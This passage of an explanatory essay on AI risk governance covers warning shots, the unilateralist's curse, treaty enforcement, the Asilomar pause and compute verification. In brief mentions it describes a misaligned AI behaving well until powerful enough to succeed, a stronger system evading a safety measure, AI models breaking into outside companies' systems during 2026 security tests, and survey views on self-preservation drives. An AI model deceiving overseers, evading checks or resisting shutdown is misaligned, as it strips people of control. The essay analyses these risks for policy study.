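Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticises both this scenario and Kasirzadeh's account of accumulative risk. He argues that in both, each change reinforces the next and hardly anyone fights back. New technologies have often provoked organised resistance, from the English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811–1812 to the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 and demanded limits on AI. Workers who lose their jobs to AI may be highly skilled professionals, who could be better at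 organising than earlier protesters. People may also react to what they expect AI to do, so the largest upheaval could come before the technology is ready.

Jedlička also expects countries to follow different paths, because the European Union has a tradition of protecting workers and China's Communist Party can control how companies use AI. He therefore doubts that all of humanity would lose its influence in the same way.

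His argument gives reason to think a smooth, unnoticed decline is less likely, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, resistance would also have to come while employers and governments still depend on people. Differences between countries could help if one showed the others how to keep people in charge, but a country that used less AI might fall behind its rivals.

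### Accidents as sudden evidence

Slow harms can take decades to become apparent, but an accident can reveal a danger in a day. A warning shot is an accident or near-accident that reveals a larger danger in time to act on it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think warning shots are one of the more plausible ways humanity might come to ban dangerous AI research.

Cappelen and colleagues set three conditions for such a ban. Decision-makers must believe that AI is extremely dangerous, they must judge that the danger outweighs the benefits, and they must be able to act together. An accident could persuade them of the danger. It could also help them act together by creating a focal point, since the ability that caused the accident would be an obvious thing to ban.

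Not every accident would persuade people to ban AI. Cappelen and colleagues expect a large accident to be more persuasive than a small one, but large accidents are also less likely, and the largest could leave nobody to impose a ban. AI must also clearly have caused the accident, and there must be no easy fix, because people will be tempted to blame human error or to correct one feature of the system and carry on.

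In 1924, a lead additive for gasoline killed workers at the plants that made it. The cause was clear, but the companies blamed carelessness and argued that drivers faced much lower exposure. Similarly, AI models broke into outside companies' systems during security tests in 2026, and no ban followed.

A large death toll alone is not enough to make people give up a technology. Cappelen and colleagues note that air pollution kills about 7 million people a year and car crashes over a million, yet people continue to burn fuel and buy larger cars. These deaths happen separately and every day, so no single event stands out as the moment to stop.

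### Three nuclear accidents

Nuclear power is the best-known case in which accidents slowed a technology. The table gives the death tolls in *Social Control of Technological Risks*.

| Accident | Early deaths from the accident | Projected later deaths from radiation | Deaths from evacuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Three Mile Island, 1979** | 0 | 0 | Not given |
| **Chernobyl, 1986** | About 35 | About 4,000 | Not given |
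| **Fukushima, 2011** | 0 from radiation | Close to 0 | About 50 |

The figure of 50 covers ill and elderly people who died because of the evacuation. Counts that also include deaths from the hardship of long displacement are much higher.

Cappelen and colleagues point out that no one has built an American nuclear plant from scratch since the Three Mile Island accident, although it injured nobody. But orders for new American reactors had already collapsed in the mid-1970s, as construction costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly, so the accident did not start the decline, though it probably made a recovery harder. The halt was also incomplete, since two new reactors opened at an existing plant in Georgia in 2023 and 2024.

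The three accidents only partly fit the conditions. All were clearly nuclear accidents, even though an earthquake and a tsunami led to the one at Fukushima. But their political effects did not depend on their death tolls, since Three Mile Island killed nobody. Fear of radiation and constant news coverage may have mattered more.

Some governments also found ways to fix the problem and keep their reactors running. Engineers modified other Soviet reactors of the Chernobyl type, and the last reactor at Chernobyl ran until 2000. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, while France kept most of its reactors and China continued to build new ones. The accidents led some countries to ban nuclear power and others to expand it more slowly, but they never led to a worldwide ban.

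We can learn even less from the case about whether rivals could agree to stop. Germany could give up nuclear power without worrying that France would gain a decisive advantage by keeping its reactors. Governments in an AI race would have that worry about their rivals, so even an accident that convinced all of them of the danger might not make any of them stop alone.

Slowing nuclear power may also have caused deaths. Campaigners delayed nuclear plants, which led to more coal use. *Social Control of Technological Risks* cites estimates that pollution from American coal plants killed 23,600 people in 2004 and, after tighter controls, 13,200 in 2010. By these estimates, three accidents like Chernobyl every year would have killed fewer people than American coal power did in 2010.

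These numbers allow a rough estimate of the deaths caused by replacing a reactor with coal. American coal plants produced about 1,850 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2010, so they caused about 7 deaths per terawatt-hour. A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year. Replacing it with coal plants like these would cause about 57 deaths a year, and replacing 70 reactors would cause about as many deaths each year as Chernobyl is likely to cause in total.

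The estimate would be much lower if gas, wind or solar power replaced the reactor. It also leaves out climate change, which counts against coal, and the land contaminated by nuclear accidents, which counts against nuclear power. Still, Three Mile Island suggests that people can overreact to a vivid accident and turn to something whose harm is greater but less visible. An accident is useful evidence only if people also compare the technology with whatever would replace it.

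### Waiting for an accident

A policy that relies on warning shots fails if none comes, and Vredenburgh thinks none is likely to come for some accumulative risks. As with the banks before the financial crisis, nothing alarming may happen until the whole system is fragile, and the first serious accident might then be one that societies cannot recover from.

Sudden dangers may also come without warning. Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred, two philosophers who replied to Cappelen and colleagues, point out that a misaligned AI system (one whose goals conflict with people's) might behave well until it is powerful enough to succeed. They add in *Automation and Its Discontents* that, to be useful as a warning, an accident would have to be alarming enough to unite governments without doing irreparable damage.

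Preventing a small accident can make a later catastrophe more likely, according to Cappelen and colleagues. In their example, a safety measure stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because nothing happens, nobody bans further research, and ten years later a stronger system evades the same measure and destroys humanity. They therefore recommend "accident leveraging", which means working to turn any accident or near-accident into support for a ban. They also see some reason to prefer laws that make companies pay for damage afterwards over laws that require a licence in advance, partly because licences would prevent more accidents.

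The ethical objection is that this could use people as a means to an end. Vredenburgh imagines a regulator who wants a ban but lacks the political support for one. The regulator deliberately enforces safety rules weakly, hoping that an accident will change people's minds. The regulator is then using the victims' suffering to help others, which many moral views forbid. A regulator who kept the rules weak only to promote economic growth would not be using the victims in this way, though the accident could be just as bad.

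Someone might still be tempted to allow an accident in the hope that it leads to a ban, but nobody knows how much an accident would raise the chance of a ban or how much a ban would reduce the risk of human extinction. Suppose the accident would kill 100,000 people but raise the chance of a ban by one percentage point, and a ban would reduce the risk of extinction by ten percentage points. Among 8 billion people, the higher chance of a ban would save 8 million lives on average. If the accident instead led governments to take over AI research and race even harder, allowing it would kill 100,000 people and increase the risk of extinction.

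The objection has little force against a milder version of the plan. Governments can try to prevent every accident and still prepare for the next one by drafting laws and agreeing on who will investigate. Cappelen and colleagues do not claim that people should let any particular accident happen. Sterri and Skjelbred also point out that people who did nothing to stop an accident will have trouble persuading anyone to act on it, which is a practical reason for prevention.

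### Job losses as the trigger

Sterri and Skjelbred propose using anger over lost jobs instead. If AI replaced many workers quickly, unions and other labour movements could demand an international ban on the most advanced AI research. Mass unemployment is harder to dismiss as a technical glitch than a single accident is, and it would affect many people who have never thought about human extinction. Small businesses and employers' organisations might join in if they also faced large losses.

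The plan depends on jobs disappearing quickly. If they disappear slowly, some workers find new ones, governments calm the rest with small concessions, and people who cannot find work may blame themselves. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that supporters of a ban might have to favour faster automation at first and oppose policies that soften its effects, such as a universal basic income.

This plan raises some of the same ethical problems as waiting for accidents. Sterri and Skjelbred think it is less objectionable, because societies usually accept automation that harms some workers if it makes most people richer in the long run. But that justification is weaker when the aim is to make workers suffer enough to protest. The plan would also be hard to carry out openly, since workers would have little reason to trust allies who had helped eliminate their jobs.

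Sterri and Skjelbred also acknowledge that unemployed experts might help terrorists misuse AI. They add that economic insecurity could bring authoritarian governments to power and increase tension between countries, which would make an international ban harder to achieve.

Dangerous AI might also arrive before mass unemployment does. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that developers need to sell useful products to attract investment, so automation should spread before AI becomes powerful enough to threaten humanity. Their argument is less convincing if investors will fund years of losses, or if a government pays for the research.

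The argument of Kulveit and colleagues implies another problem with timing. Large job losses would give workers a reason to organise but make strikes less effective, because employers would need fewer workers. A labour movement would have its best chance while many people already feared for their jobs but companies still could not operate without them.

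## Disagreement about how large the risk is

Companies racing to win can take too much risk, but so can a group whose members all want only what is best for everyone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes how this happens when any member can act alone and the members disagree about whether the action is safe.

### The most optimistic party decides

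Suppose five laboratories could each release a new organism, and releasing it would be harmful. Each laboratory studies the question and has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that the release is safe. The chance that all five get it right is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so there is a 41% chance that someone releases the organism. With *N* laboratories and an error rate of *p*, the chance is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ,

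which reaches 88% with 20 laboratories. This is the unilateralist's curse.

These laboratories' estimates are unbiased but scatter around the truth, and the laboratory with the highest estimate decides for everyone. Something similar happens at auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

In Bostrom and colleagues' model, each party's estimate is the true value of the action plus a random error, and a party acts if its estimate is above zero. The table gives value in units of the typical error (one standard deviation).

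| True value of the action | Chance that a lone party acts | Chance that at least one of five acts |
|---|---|---|
| **−0.5** | 31% | 84% |
| **−1** | 16% | 58% |
| **−2** | 2% | 11% |

The curse is weak when the harm is large compared with the errors in people's estimates, because almost everyone notices it. But if the errors doubled, the chance that someone took an action worth −2 would rise from 11% to 58%. Someone is therefore most likely to support a disastrous action when the technology is new and estimates vary widely.

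One of the paper's historical cases is the arrival of wild rabbits in Australia. Many people could have introduced them, but one landowner was enough. Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two in 1859, expecting them to do little harm, but they multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Austin also wanted something to hunt, so he was not acting purely for the common good.

The curse counts as a collective action failure because the five laboratories would all have agreed beforehand to be bound by a majority vote. But a fine equal to the harm, which works in a prisoner's dilemma, would not help here, because the laboratories already take the harm to everyone into account and one of them has misjudged it.

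### When everyone makes the same mistake

The 41% figure applies if the laboratories make their mistakes independently. But laboratories that read the same papers and run the same tests will often be wrong together. Suppose that half the time, all five rely on the same evidence and reach the same conclusion, which is wrong in 10% of cases. The rest of the time, they judge independently. The table gives the chance that a harmful release goes ahead.

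| Approvals needed | Independent errors | Shared half the time | Always shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Any one of five** | 41% | 25% | 10% |
| **Three of five** | 0.9% | 5% | 10% |
| **All five** | 0.001% | 5% | 10% |

When the five laboratories share evidence, they behave more like one, which weakens the curse but also removes most of the protection a vote would give. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Jury Theorems* explains that a majority, however large, can be no more reliable than the evidence its members share. If that evidence misleads people in one case out of ten, even a million voters will get about one case in ten wrong.

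Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured shared errors among 28 language models on tasks such as judging whether a program was correct. Errors had a correlation of about 0.6 between models from different families. By their formula, if each model is right 80% of the time, a majority vote would still be wrong in about 14% of cases however many such models voted, compared with 20% for a single model. Asking the same model several times hardly helped. A company that relied on a panel of AI systems to decide whether its next step was safe would therefore get much less protection than if the systems made their errors independently.

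### Ways to combine judgements

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which says that parties who could each act alone should be less willing to do so, to the point where the group as a whole acts neither too often nor too rarely.

People who disagree about the size of a risk can start by sharing their data and reasoning. Aumann proved that perfectly rational people who start from the same assumptions, and who know each other's conclusions, cannot disagree. Real people start from different assumptions, so they often still disagree after seeing the same evidence. Sharing can also be dangerous, for example if the information explains how to make a virus more contagious.

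A party that cannot consult the others can still allow for the unilateralist's curse. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on LessWrong, considers scientists who could each publish a risky paper. One scientist's decision matters only if nobody else publishes, and in that case the others probably thought the paper harmful, which gives her a reason to doubt her own judgement. But if everyone reasoned this way, nobody would ever publish, and their silence would not be evidence that they thought the paper harmful. In the post's equilibrium, a scientist who thinks the paper is good therefore publishes only some of the time.

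The next table applies the post's formulas to 15 scientists who are each right 75% of the time, assuming both kinds of mistake are equally bad. In this case, a scientist who thinks the paper is good and allows for the curse publishes it about 15% of the time.

| How the scientists decide | A harmful paper appears | A useful paper never appears |
|---|---|---|
| **Each follows her own judgement** | 99% | Almost 0% |
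| **Each allows for the curse** | 43% | 18% |
| **Majority vote** | 2% | 2% |

Allowing for the curse helps, but voting works far better as long as the scientists' errors are independent. The post argues that at least some firms can realistically reason this carefully, citing a study in which bidders in US federal auctions behaved much as they should under the theory.

Bostrom and colleagues doubt that most people can do these calculations, so they suggest simpler rules. People can defer to laws and institutions that stop anyone from acting alone, or they can hold a majority vote. If a vote is impossible, they can limit themselves to actions they believe a majority would approve. A scientist who follows these rules can keep her own opinion and defer only in her actions.

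It is less clear who should vote. If only the parties able to act have a vote, the result will tend to favour going ahead, because some of those who thought the technology too dangerous will never have developed it. A vote among the leading AI companies would have this problem. Bostrom and colleagues also consider a country that wants to vote but intends to proceed whatever the result. The others have reason to exclude it, though a vote does little good if the excluded country acts anyway.

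### The case for acting alone

The strongest evidence against the principle of conformity comes from history. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most officials who could have leaked them presumably thought it wrong to do so. An earlier draft of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) admitted that the principle seemed to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, and called this "embarrassing". David Hornbein, in *The unilateralist's curse is mostly good* (2020), adds Harriet Tubman and the doctor Ignaz Semmelweis as examples. He argues that people already face strong pressure to conform, including lawsuits, lost funding and loyalty to friends, and that a general rule against acting alone would slow progress in most fields.

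Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They also accept that the curse may have done some good in the past by offsetting too much deference to authority. In that case, removing it would help only where that deference has already weakened, as they think it has in science. One reader of Hornbein's post pointed out that the model does not fit his examples well, because Galileo and the Church did not share an idea of the common good.

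The 2013 draft raises another objection, which the published paper leaves out. Conformity helps any group coordinate, including a cartel of mafia bosses that society would prefer to see break up.

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, thinks that existing institutions often handle the unilateralist's curse well enough. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. Armstrong argues that she should pass it on even if she may be too optimistic, because later trials are there to catch her mistake. He expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he places future AI in all three groups. His argument is a better answer to Hornbein than the appeal to memory, because it limits conformity to cases where nobody is likely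 to catch a mistake in time.

### When any party can block

If every party has to agree before anyone can act, the most cautious one decides. Suppose the organism is useful, and each of the five laboratories has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it harmful. The chance that at least one blocks it is again 41%. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem in reverse and give vetoes in the United Nations Security Council as an example, although some of those vetoes reflect national interests more than honest doubts.

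The best voting rule depends on how bad it is to take a harmful step compared with losing a useful one. If useful and harmful steps are equally common and the five laboratories err independently, a simple majority is best when taking a harmful step is less than 9 times as bad. Requiring four votes out of five is best when it is between 9 and 729 times as bad, and giving every laboratory a veto is best only when it is more than 729 times as bad.

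Golden Rice is the standard example of a useful technology kept out of use by caution. In 2000 the biologists Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer announced that they had engineered rice to produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds hundreds of thousands of children a year, and about half of them die within a year of going blind. Yet no country allowed farmers to grow the rice commercially until the Philippines did in 2021, and an appeals court there revoked that permission in April 2024.

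Supporters of Golden Rice point out how many people could stop it. Regulators in each country had to approve it, opponents could go to court, and in 2013 protesters destroyed a field trial in the Philippines. Food regulators in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States have found it safe to eat. In a small feeding study published in 2009, adults converted its beta-carotene into vitamin A efficiently. The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that the delay had already led to the loss of at least 1.4 million years of life in India.

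Opponents, including Greenpeace and the Filipino farmers' network MASIPAG, argue that Golden Rice could spread its genes to other varieties and that better diets and vitamin capsules are safer remedies for vitamin A deficiency. The deficiency rate among young Filipino children fell from about 40% in 2003 to about 15% in 2008 without Golden Rice. When the court ruled, nobody had shown that growing the rice reduces deficiency across a community.

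The opponents also did not cause all of the delay. The first version of golden rice contained little beta-carotene, and a much richer one appeared only in 2005. In 2014 the International Rice Research Institute, which was developing the crop, reported that its yields were still lower than those of the varieties farmers preferred. Wesseler and Zilberman count losses from 2002, when no variety was ready for farmers to plant, so their figure probably overstates the losses caused by opposition. Potrykus, however, blames regulation for slowing the technical work as well.

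If disagreement among experts is enough to stop a crop, the most cautious expert has a veto. The developers of Golden Rice applied for approval in the Philippines and Bangladesh in 2017. Bangladesh went years without deciding, and a Philippine court blocked the crop partly because scientists disagreed about its safety.

A government can later approve a crop that it wrongly blocked, while nobody could recall the rabbits Austin released. This is a reason to be stricter about actions that are hard to reverse, but delay can also do permanent harm, because children who went blind while the crop was blocked would not get their sight back.

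### How far experts disagree about AI

Estimates of the risk from AI vary enormously. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on AI, considers it practically zero. When views differ this much, at least one capable developer is likely to think the next step is safe, whether or not it is.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief. One group sees AI as a tool that people can control and tends to want AGI sooner. The other expects advanced AI to develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation. The table gives the share of all respondents who agreed with each statement.

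| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| **Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks** | 77% |
| **Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI** | 51% |
| **Catastrophic risks are overstated** | 43% |
| **AGI is too far away to worry about** | 42% |
| **People can always turn off an AI that behaves badly** | 35% |

The least worried experts also knew the least about safety research. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would have reason to seek power and avoid being turned off. Field suggests that explaining such ideas better would help. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers, so the survey cannot show that learning about safety makes experts more worried.

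Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and about ten of the respondents were safety researchers, mostly from a single fellowship programme. The survey also came before the advances of 2026, so fewer experts would probably say now that AGI is too far away to worry about.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast to find out why people disagree about the risks of AI. They used language models to break each guest's argument into facts, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions and values, and compared optimists with pessimists. On existential risk, the two sides disagreed mainly about forecasts and causes. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for instance, both consider human extinction unacceptable and agree about what current systems can do, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from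 a failure.

Evidence could in principle settle disagreements about forecasts and causal claims, but it has been slow to do so. Koçak and colleagues cite a project, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2024, in which experts from both sides spent months discussing AI risk and hardly moved closer to agreement. At the end, the typical worried participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at about 20%, while the typical sceptic put it at about 0.1%.

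Values may also matter more than the podcast analysis suggests. Guests left 42% of their value judgements unstated, more than any other kind of premise, and the language models had to infer them. People may not give their real reasons in public, especially if they own shares in an AI company.

### What the public wants

Americans agree more than experts do about how fast AI should be developed. In a Gallup survey in spring 2025, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, and 9% wanted the fastest possible development even with fewer rules. Roussel and colleagues report that 64% of Americans believe nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. That figure comes from an October 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, but Roussel and colleagues say a Reuters/Ipsos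 poll supports it.

These answers show that respondents prefer caution, but not how much they would give up for it. The superintelligence question did not include any downside of caution, such as slower medical progress or a Chinese lead. Respondents who agree that AI should be "safe" may also have very different levels of risk in mind.

The public and AI experts differ most about who will benefit from AI. The Pew Research Center reported in April 2025 that 56% of the experts expected it to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. The experts may understand the technology better, but they are also more likely to profit from it.

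### When more evidence would not help

Jones and Bostrom both pointed out that people who agree about the danger can still want a different pace, depending on their wealth, age or health. According to Koçak and colleagues, Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs. They disagree partly about cause and effect, such as whether the gains will go to a few people, and partly about whether the transition is worth the loss of stability.

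Pooling judgements makes sense when people are estimating the same quantity, because their errors tend to cancel out. If they disagree because their interests differ, there are no errors to cancel out, and a vote only decides whose interests come first.

In *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (2015), the economist Martin Weitzman studies this kind of conflict in the case of cooling the planet with reflective particles. He points out that one medium-sized country could afford to do this alone, so the country that wants the most cooling would set the temperature for everyone. He calls this the "free-driver" problem, in contrast to the free-rider problem of cutting emissions, where each country does too little.

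His solution is a vote that requires more than a simple majority. Suppose each unit of cooling beyond what a country wants does it λ of harm, and each unit short of what it wants does it 1 − λ. If a share *s* of countries wants more, another unit brings a total gain when *s*(1 − λ) is greater than (1 − *s*)λ, which means

*s* > λ.

If too much cooling is three times as bad as too little, the threshold λ is three quarters, so countries should add more cooling only while over three quarters of them want it. The rule requires no payments between countries, but they would have to agree on λ, and the country that wants the most cooling would have to accept being outvoted.

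A laboratory experiment supports Weitzman's prediction. *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty* (Tavoni, 2020) reports that players cooled the planet more than was best for the group. Letting players cancel out each other's cooling did not solve the problem and led to heavy losses and very unequal payoffs.

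## Making an agreement and keeping it

Rivals who agree that a technology is moving too fast still have to write an agreement that holds. Suppose five AI companies promise to stop training models above a certain size for a year. If a sixth company refuses to join, it can take the lead, and the danger continues. Because the promise limits only size, members can improve their models in other ways, such as the reinforcement learning that companies turned to after pretraining. A member could also train a large model in secret, so the others need a way to detect cheating and a penalty larger than the gain from it. Many such penalties are not credible because they would also hurt the members who impose them.

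A pause costs some companies more than others. A company with little cash might not survive a year without a new product. It will stay out of the agreement unless the others compensate it, and they may not want to pay a rival. The companies must also agree on a test for when the pause ends. Without one, those who want to resume will say the danger has passed, and those who fear a permanent pause will refuse to sign.

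### Why few countries join a demanding treaty

No court can force a country to join a treaty or stay in it. The economist Scott Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, argues that treaties must therefore be self-enforcing, meaning that countries must find it in their own interest to join and comply, and must be willing to carry out any punishment they threaten.

A simple version of his theory has ten identical countries. Each can cut its pollution at a cost of 3.5, and each cut brings a benefit of 1 to every country. A country that acted alone would lose 2.5, so none acts alone. If four countries sign a treaty, each receives 4 and pays 3.5, a gain of 0.5. If one of them left, the other three would stop cutting, because each would receive only 3 for the 3.5 it paid, and the country that left would lose its gain of 0.5. With five members, each gains 1.5, but a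 member that left would still receive 4 from the others' cuts and pay nothing. The treaty therefore ends up with four members, although each country would gain 6.5 if all ten joined.

| Cost of a cut | Countries that join | Gain per country if all ten joined | Average gain per country from the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1.5** | 2 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| **3.5** | 4 | 6.5 | 2.6 |
| **8.5** | 9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

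Only two countries join when cooperation would be most valuable, although almost all join when there is little to gain. When cuts are cheap, a small group will keep making them no matter who leaves, so leaving has no consequences. Barrett finds more generally that cooperation is often hardest where it would bring the largest gains.

Countries can also choose how much to promise. Suppose that each further cut costs more than the last, so that cutting by *x* units costs *x*²/2. A country that considers only itself cuts by 1 unit. The next table shows how much each country gains if all ten cut by more than 1 unit, and how much one country saves by going back to 1 unit while the others keep their promise.

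| Cut by each country | Gain to each country | Saving from cheating |
|---|---|---|
| **2** | 8.5 | 0.5 |
| **4** | 22.5 | 4.5 |
| **10** | 40.5 | 40.5 |

If the most severe penalty that members would actually impose is worth 1, all ten countries can keep a promise to cut by 2 each, but not by 4. This shallow treaty brings a total gain of 85. If three countries instead made a deeper treaty that was best for the three of them, they would cut by 3 each, and the total gain across all ten countries would be only 48. VoxEU's *global environmental problems need regional solutions* similarly summarises Barrett's 1994 prediction that either many countries promise very little or a few promise a lot.

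Countries have an excellent record of complying with treaties, but Barrett (2008) points out in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that they may avoid promising anything difficult. Almost every country has joined the 1992 United Nations climate convention, and Barrett observes that compliance was perfect because the convention did not require anyone to cut emissions.

Data on more than 200 environmental treaties support part of the theory. *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* finds that fewer countries join treaties with more specific obligations, and that more join treaties that offer them assistance. Monitoring and enforcement did not seem to deter countries, though negotiators may include these provisions mainly where they expect little resistance. The trade-off between deeper obligations and wider participation may also be avoidable.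 Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, shows that for many problems it disappears if members' obligations can differ.

### How the ozone treaty succeeded

CFCs were once common in refrigerators and aerosol sprays. In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. According to Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), American consumers soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. The US government banned most uses of CFCs in sprays in 1978. European governments resisted similar limits, and Britain in particular wanted to protect its main producer, Imperial Chemical Industries.

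The politics changed after researchers reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. The next year DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, announced its support for international limits. It had made progress on substitutes and may have expected to sell more of them than its foreign competitors would. The US government also compared the costs and benefits of limits. The table gives its estimates, in 1985 dollars.

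| | No controls | United States acts alone | International treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Benefit to the United States** | – | $1,373 billion | $3,575 billion |
| **Cost to the United States** | – | $21 billion | $21 billion |
| **Ozone lost by 2050** | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| **Ozone lost by 2100** | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

Most of the estimated benefit came from preventing deaths from skin cancer. On these figures, the United States would gain from cutting CFCs even if nobody else did, so it was not in a prisoner's dilemma. Sunstein considers this the main reason the treaty succeeded. But acting alone would only have delayed the damage, since other countries were using more CFCs every year.

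The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1998. In 1990 its members agreed to eliminate CFCs by 2000. Poorer countries could increase their use for ten years before making cuts, and a fund paid for by rich countries covered their costs. Barrett reports that the fund had received $2.27 billion by July 2007.

Members also agreed not to trade CFCs, or products containing them, with countries outside the treaty. Once most countries had joined, an outsider would have lost most of its suppliers and customers. Members had a reason to carry out this threat, because CFC production could otherwise have moved to non-members, but they never had to. Barrett says that when Russia seemed likely to break its obligations in the 1990s, the hint of trade restrictions was enough to deter it.

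The treaty has almost eliminated the chemicals it covers. According to Infostart's *Fény az alagút végén* (2026), the World Meteorological Organization says that 99% of ozone-destroying substances are no longer on the market. Ozone is projected to return to 1980 levels in 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to Down To Earth's *World Ozone Day*. The size of the Antarctic hole still varies with the weather. It was unusually small in 2025, but ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports that a strong polar vortex made it much larger the next year. Scientists estimate that the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if chemical levels had been the same as in 2000.

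### How the Kyoto Protocol failed

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set targets for industrialised countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 5% on average between 2008 and 2012. The United States never ratified it. Sunstein reports that prominent studies at the time expected the treaty to cost the United States more than the country would gain, even if every member complied. China and India joined, but the treaty set no limits on their emissions. Russia received more emission allowances than it needed and could sell the surplus, so another country could buy it to comply without anyone cutting emissions.

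Under the Kyoto Protocol, Canada promised to reduce its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level. In 2005 its emissions were about 30 percentage points above that target. The penalty for missing a target was mild. A country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. As Barrett points out, the limit for that period required the country's own consent, so it could insist on a looser one. A country could also leave the protocol, and in 2011 Canada announced that it would.

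Penalties work better when someone else has a reason to impose them. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization ruled that they broke its rules. The ruling allowed the European Union to retaliate with its own tariffs, and it chose products such as citrus fruit from Florida, a state that could decide the next presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to begin.

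Adding trade restrictions to Kyoto would not have been simple. Montreal's members could restrict trade in a short list of products, but making almost anything releases greenhouse gases, and making two identical products can release very different amounts. Barrett also warns that countries facing a tougher penalty may insist on weaker obligations.

We can't tell from this comparison how much of Montreal's success came from its design, because the problem was also easier. Substitutes for CFCs were cheap, while giving up fossil fuels meant changing most of the economy. Slowing AI looks more like Kyoto in this respect, because nothing else offers developers the same rewards. But AI depends on advanced chips from a few manufacturers, so members of an AI treaty could refuse to supply them to outsiders, much as Montreal's members threatened to do with CFCs.

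### The pause in recombinant DNA research

Scientists once paused a new technology without a treaty. In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter about recombinant DNA, a method of joining genes from different organisms. The committee feared that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses, or genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, might escape from a laboratory and infect people. It asked scientists everywhere to put off the most worrying experiments until an international meeting could discuss the danger. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

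The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. About 140 people attended, mostly biologists. They agreed to let most of the work resume under safety rules, with riskier experiments requiring more secure laboratories or weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments remained off limits. The pause had lasted about seven months, though many American researchers waited for the official guidelines that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued in June 1976. The NIH relaxed these over the following years as evidence grew that the dangers were smaller than feared.

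The people who asked for the pause were among the few who could do the experiments, and they could stop doing them. In the United States they depended heavily on the NIH for money, so the NIH could enforce its guidelines by withdrawing grants. The guidelines did not bind private companies, but the field had hardly any. Genentech, one of the first, opened in 1976. There was already some commercial interest, though. Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic method in November 1974, in the middle of the pause.

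The pause also required little sacrifice from each scientist. It covered only some experiments, and the letter had proposed a meeting for early the next year, so a laboratory that complied risked a few months' delay and perhaps the loss of a discovery. An AI company that stopped could lose customers, investors and its lead, and its rivals have no common funding agency that could make them stop too. Berg wrote in 2008 that an approach like Asilomar would come too late once company scientists dominated a field.

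### Checking who is training what

A pause in AI would need better evidence of compliance than the biologists had. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, slow detection can keep a race going. Since nobody can inspect a rival's ideas, most proposals call for tracking the chips used to train and run large models.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers of checks, some built into chips or attached to them and others relying on people. Inspectors would need to confirm that companies were using their declared chips as they claimed. They could repeat part of a training run on secure chips to see whether it gave the same result, and compare a data centre's electricity use with the computing its owner reported. They would also need to look for undeclared chips.

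Small errors in these checks could hide a lot of computing. Suppose a company declares 100,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second in practice. If inspectors can account for the computing only to within 5%, the company could secretly use 5,000 chips and complete 10²⁶ operations in about eight months. With a 1% margin, the same run would take about three years. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, functions built into the chips might eventually leave the smallest margin of error.

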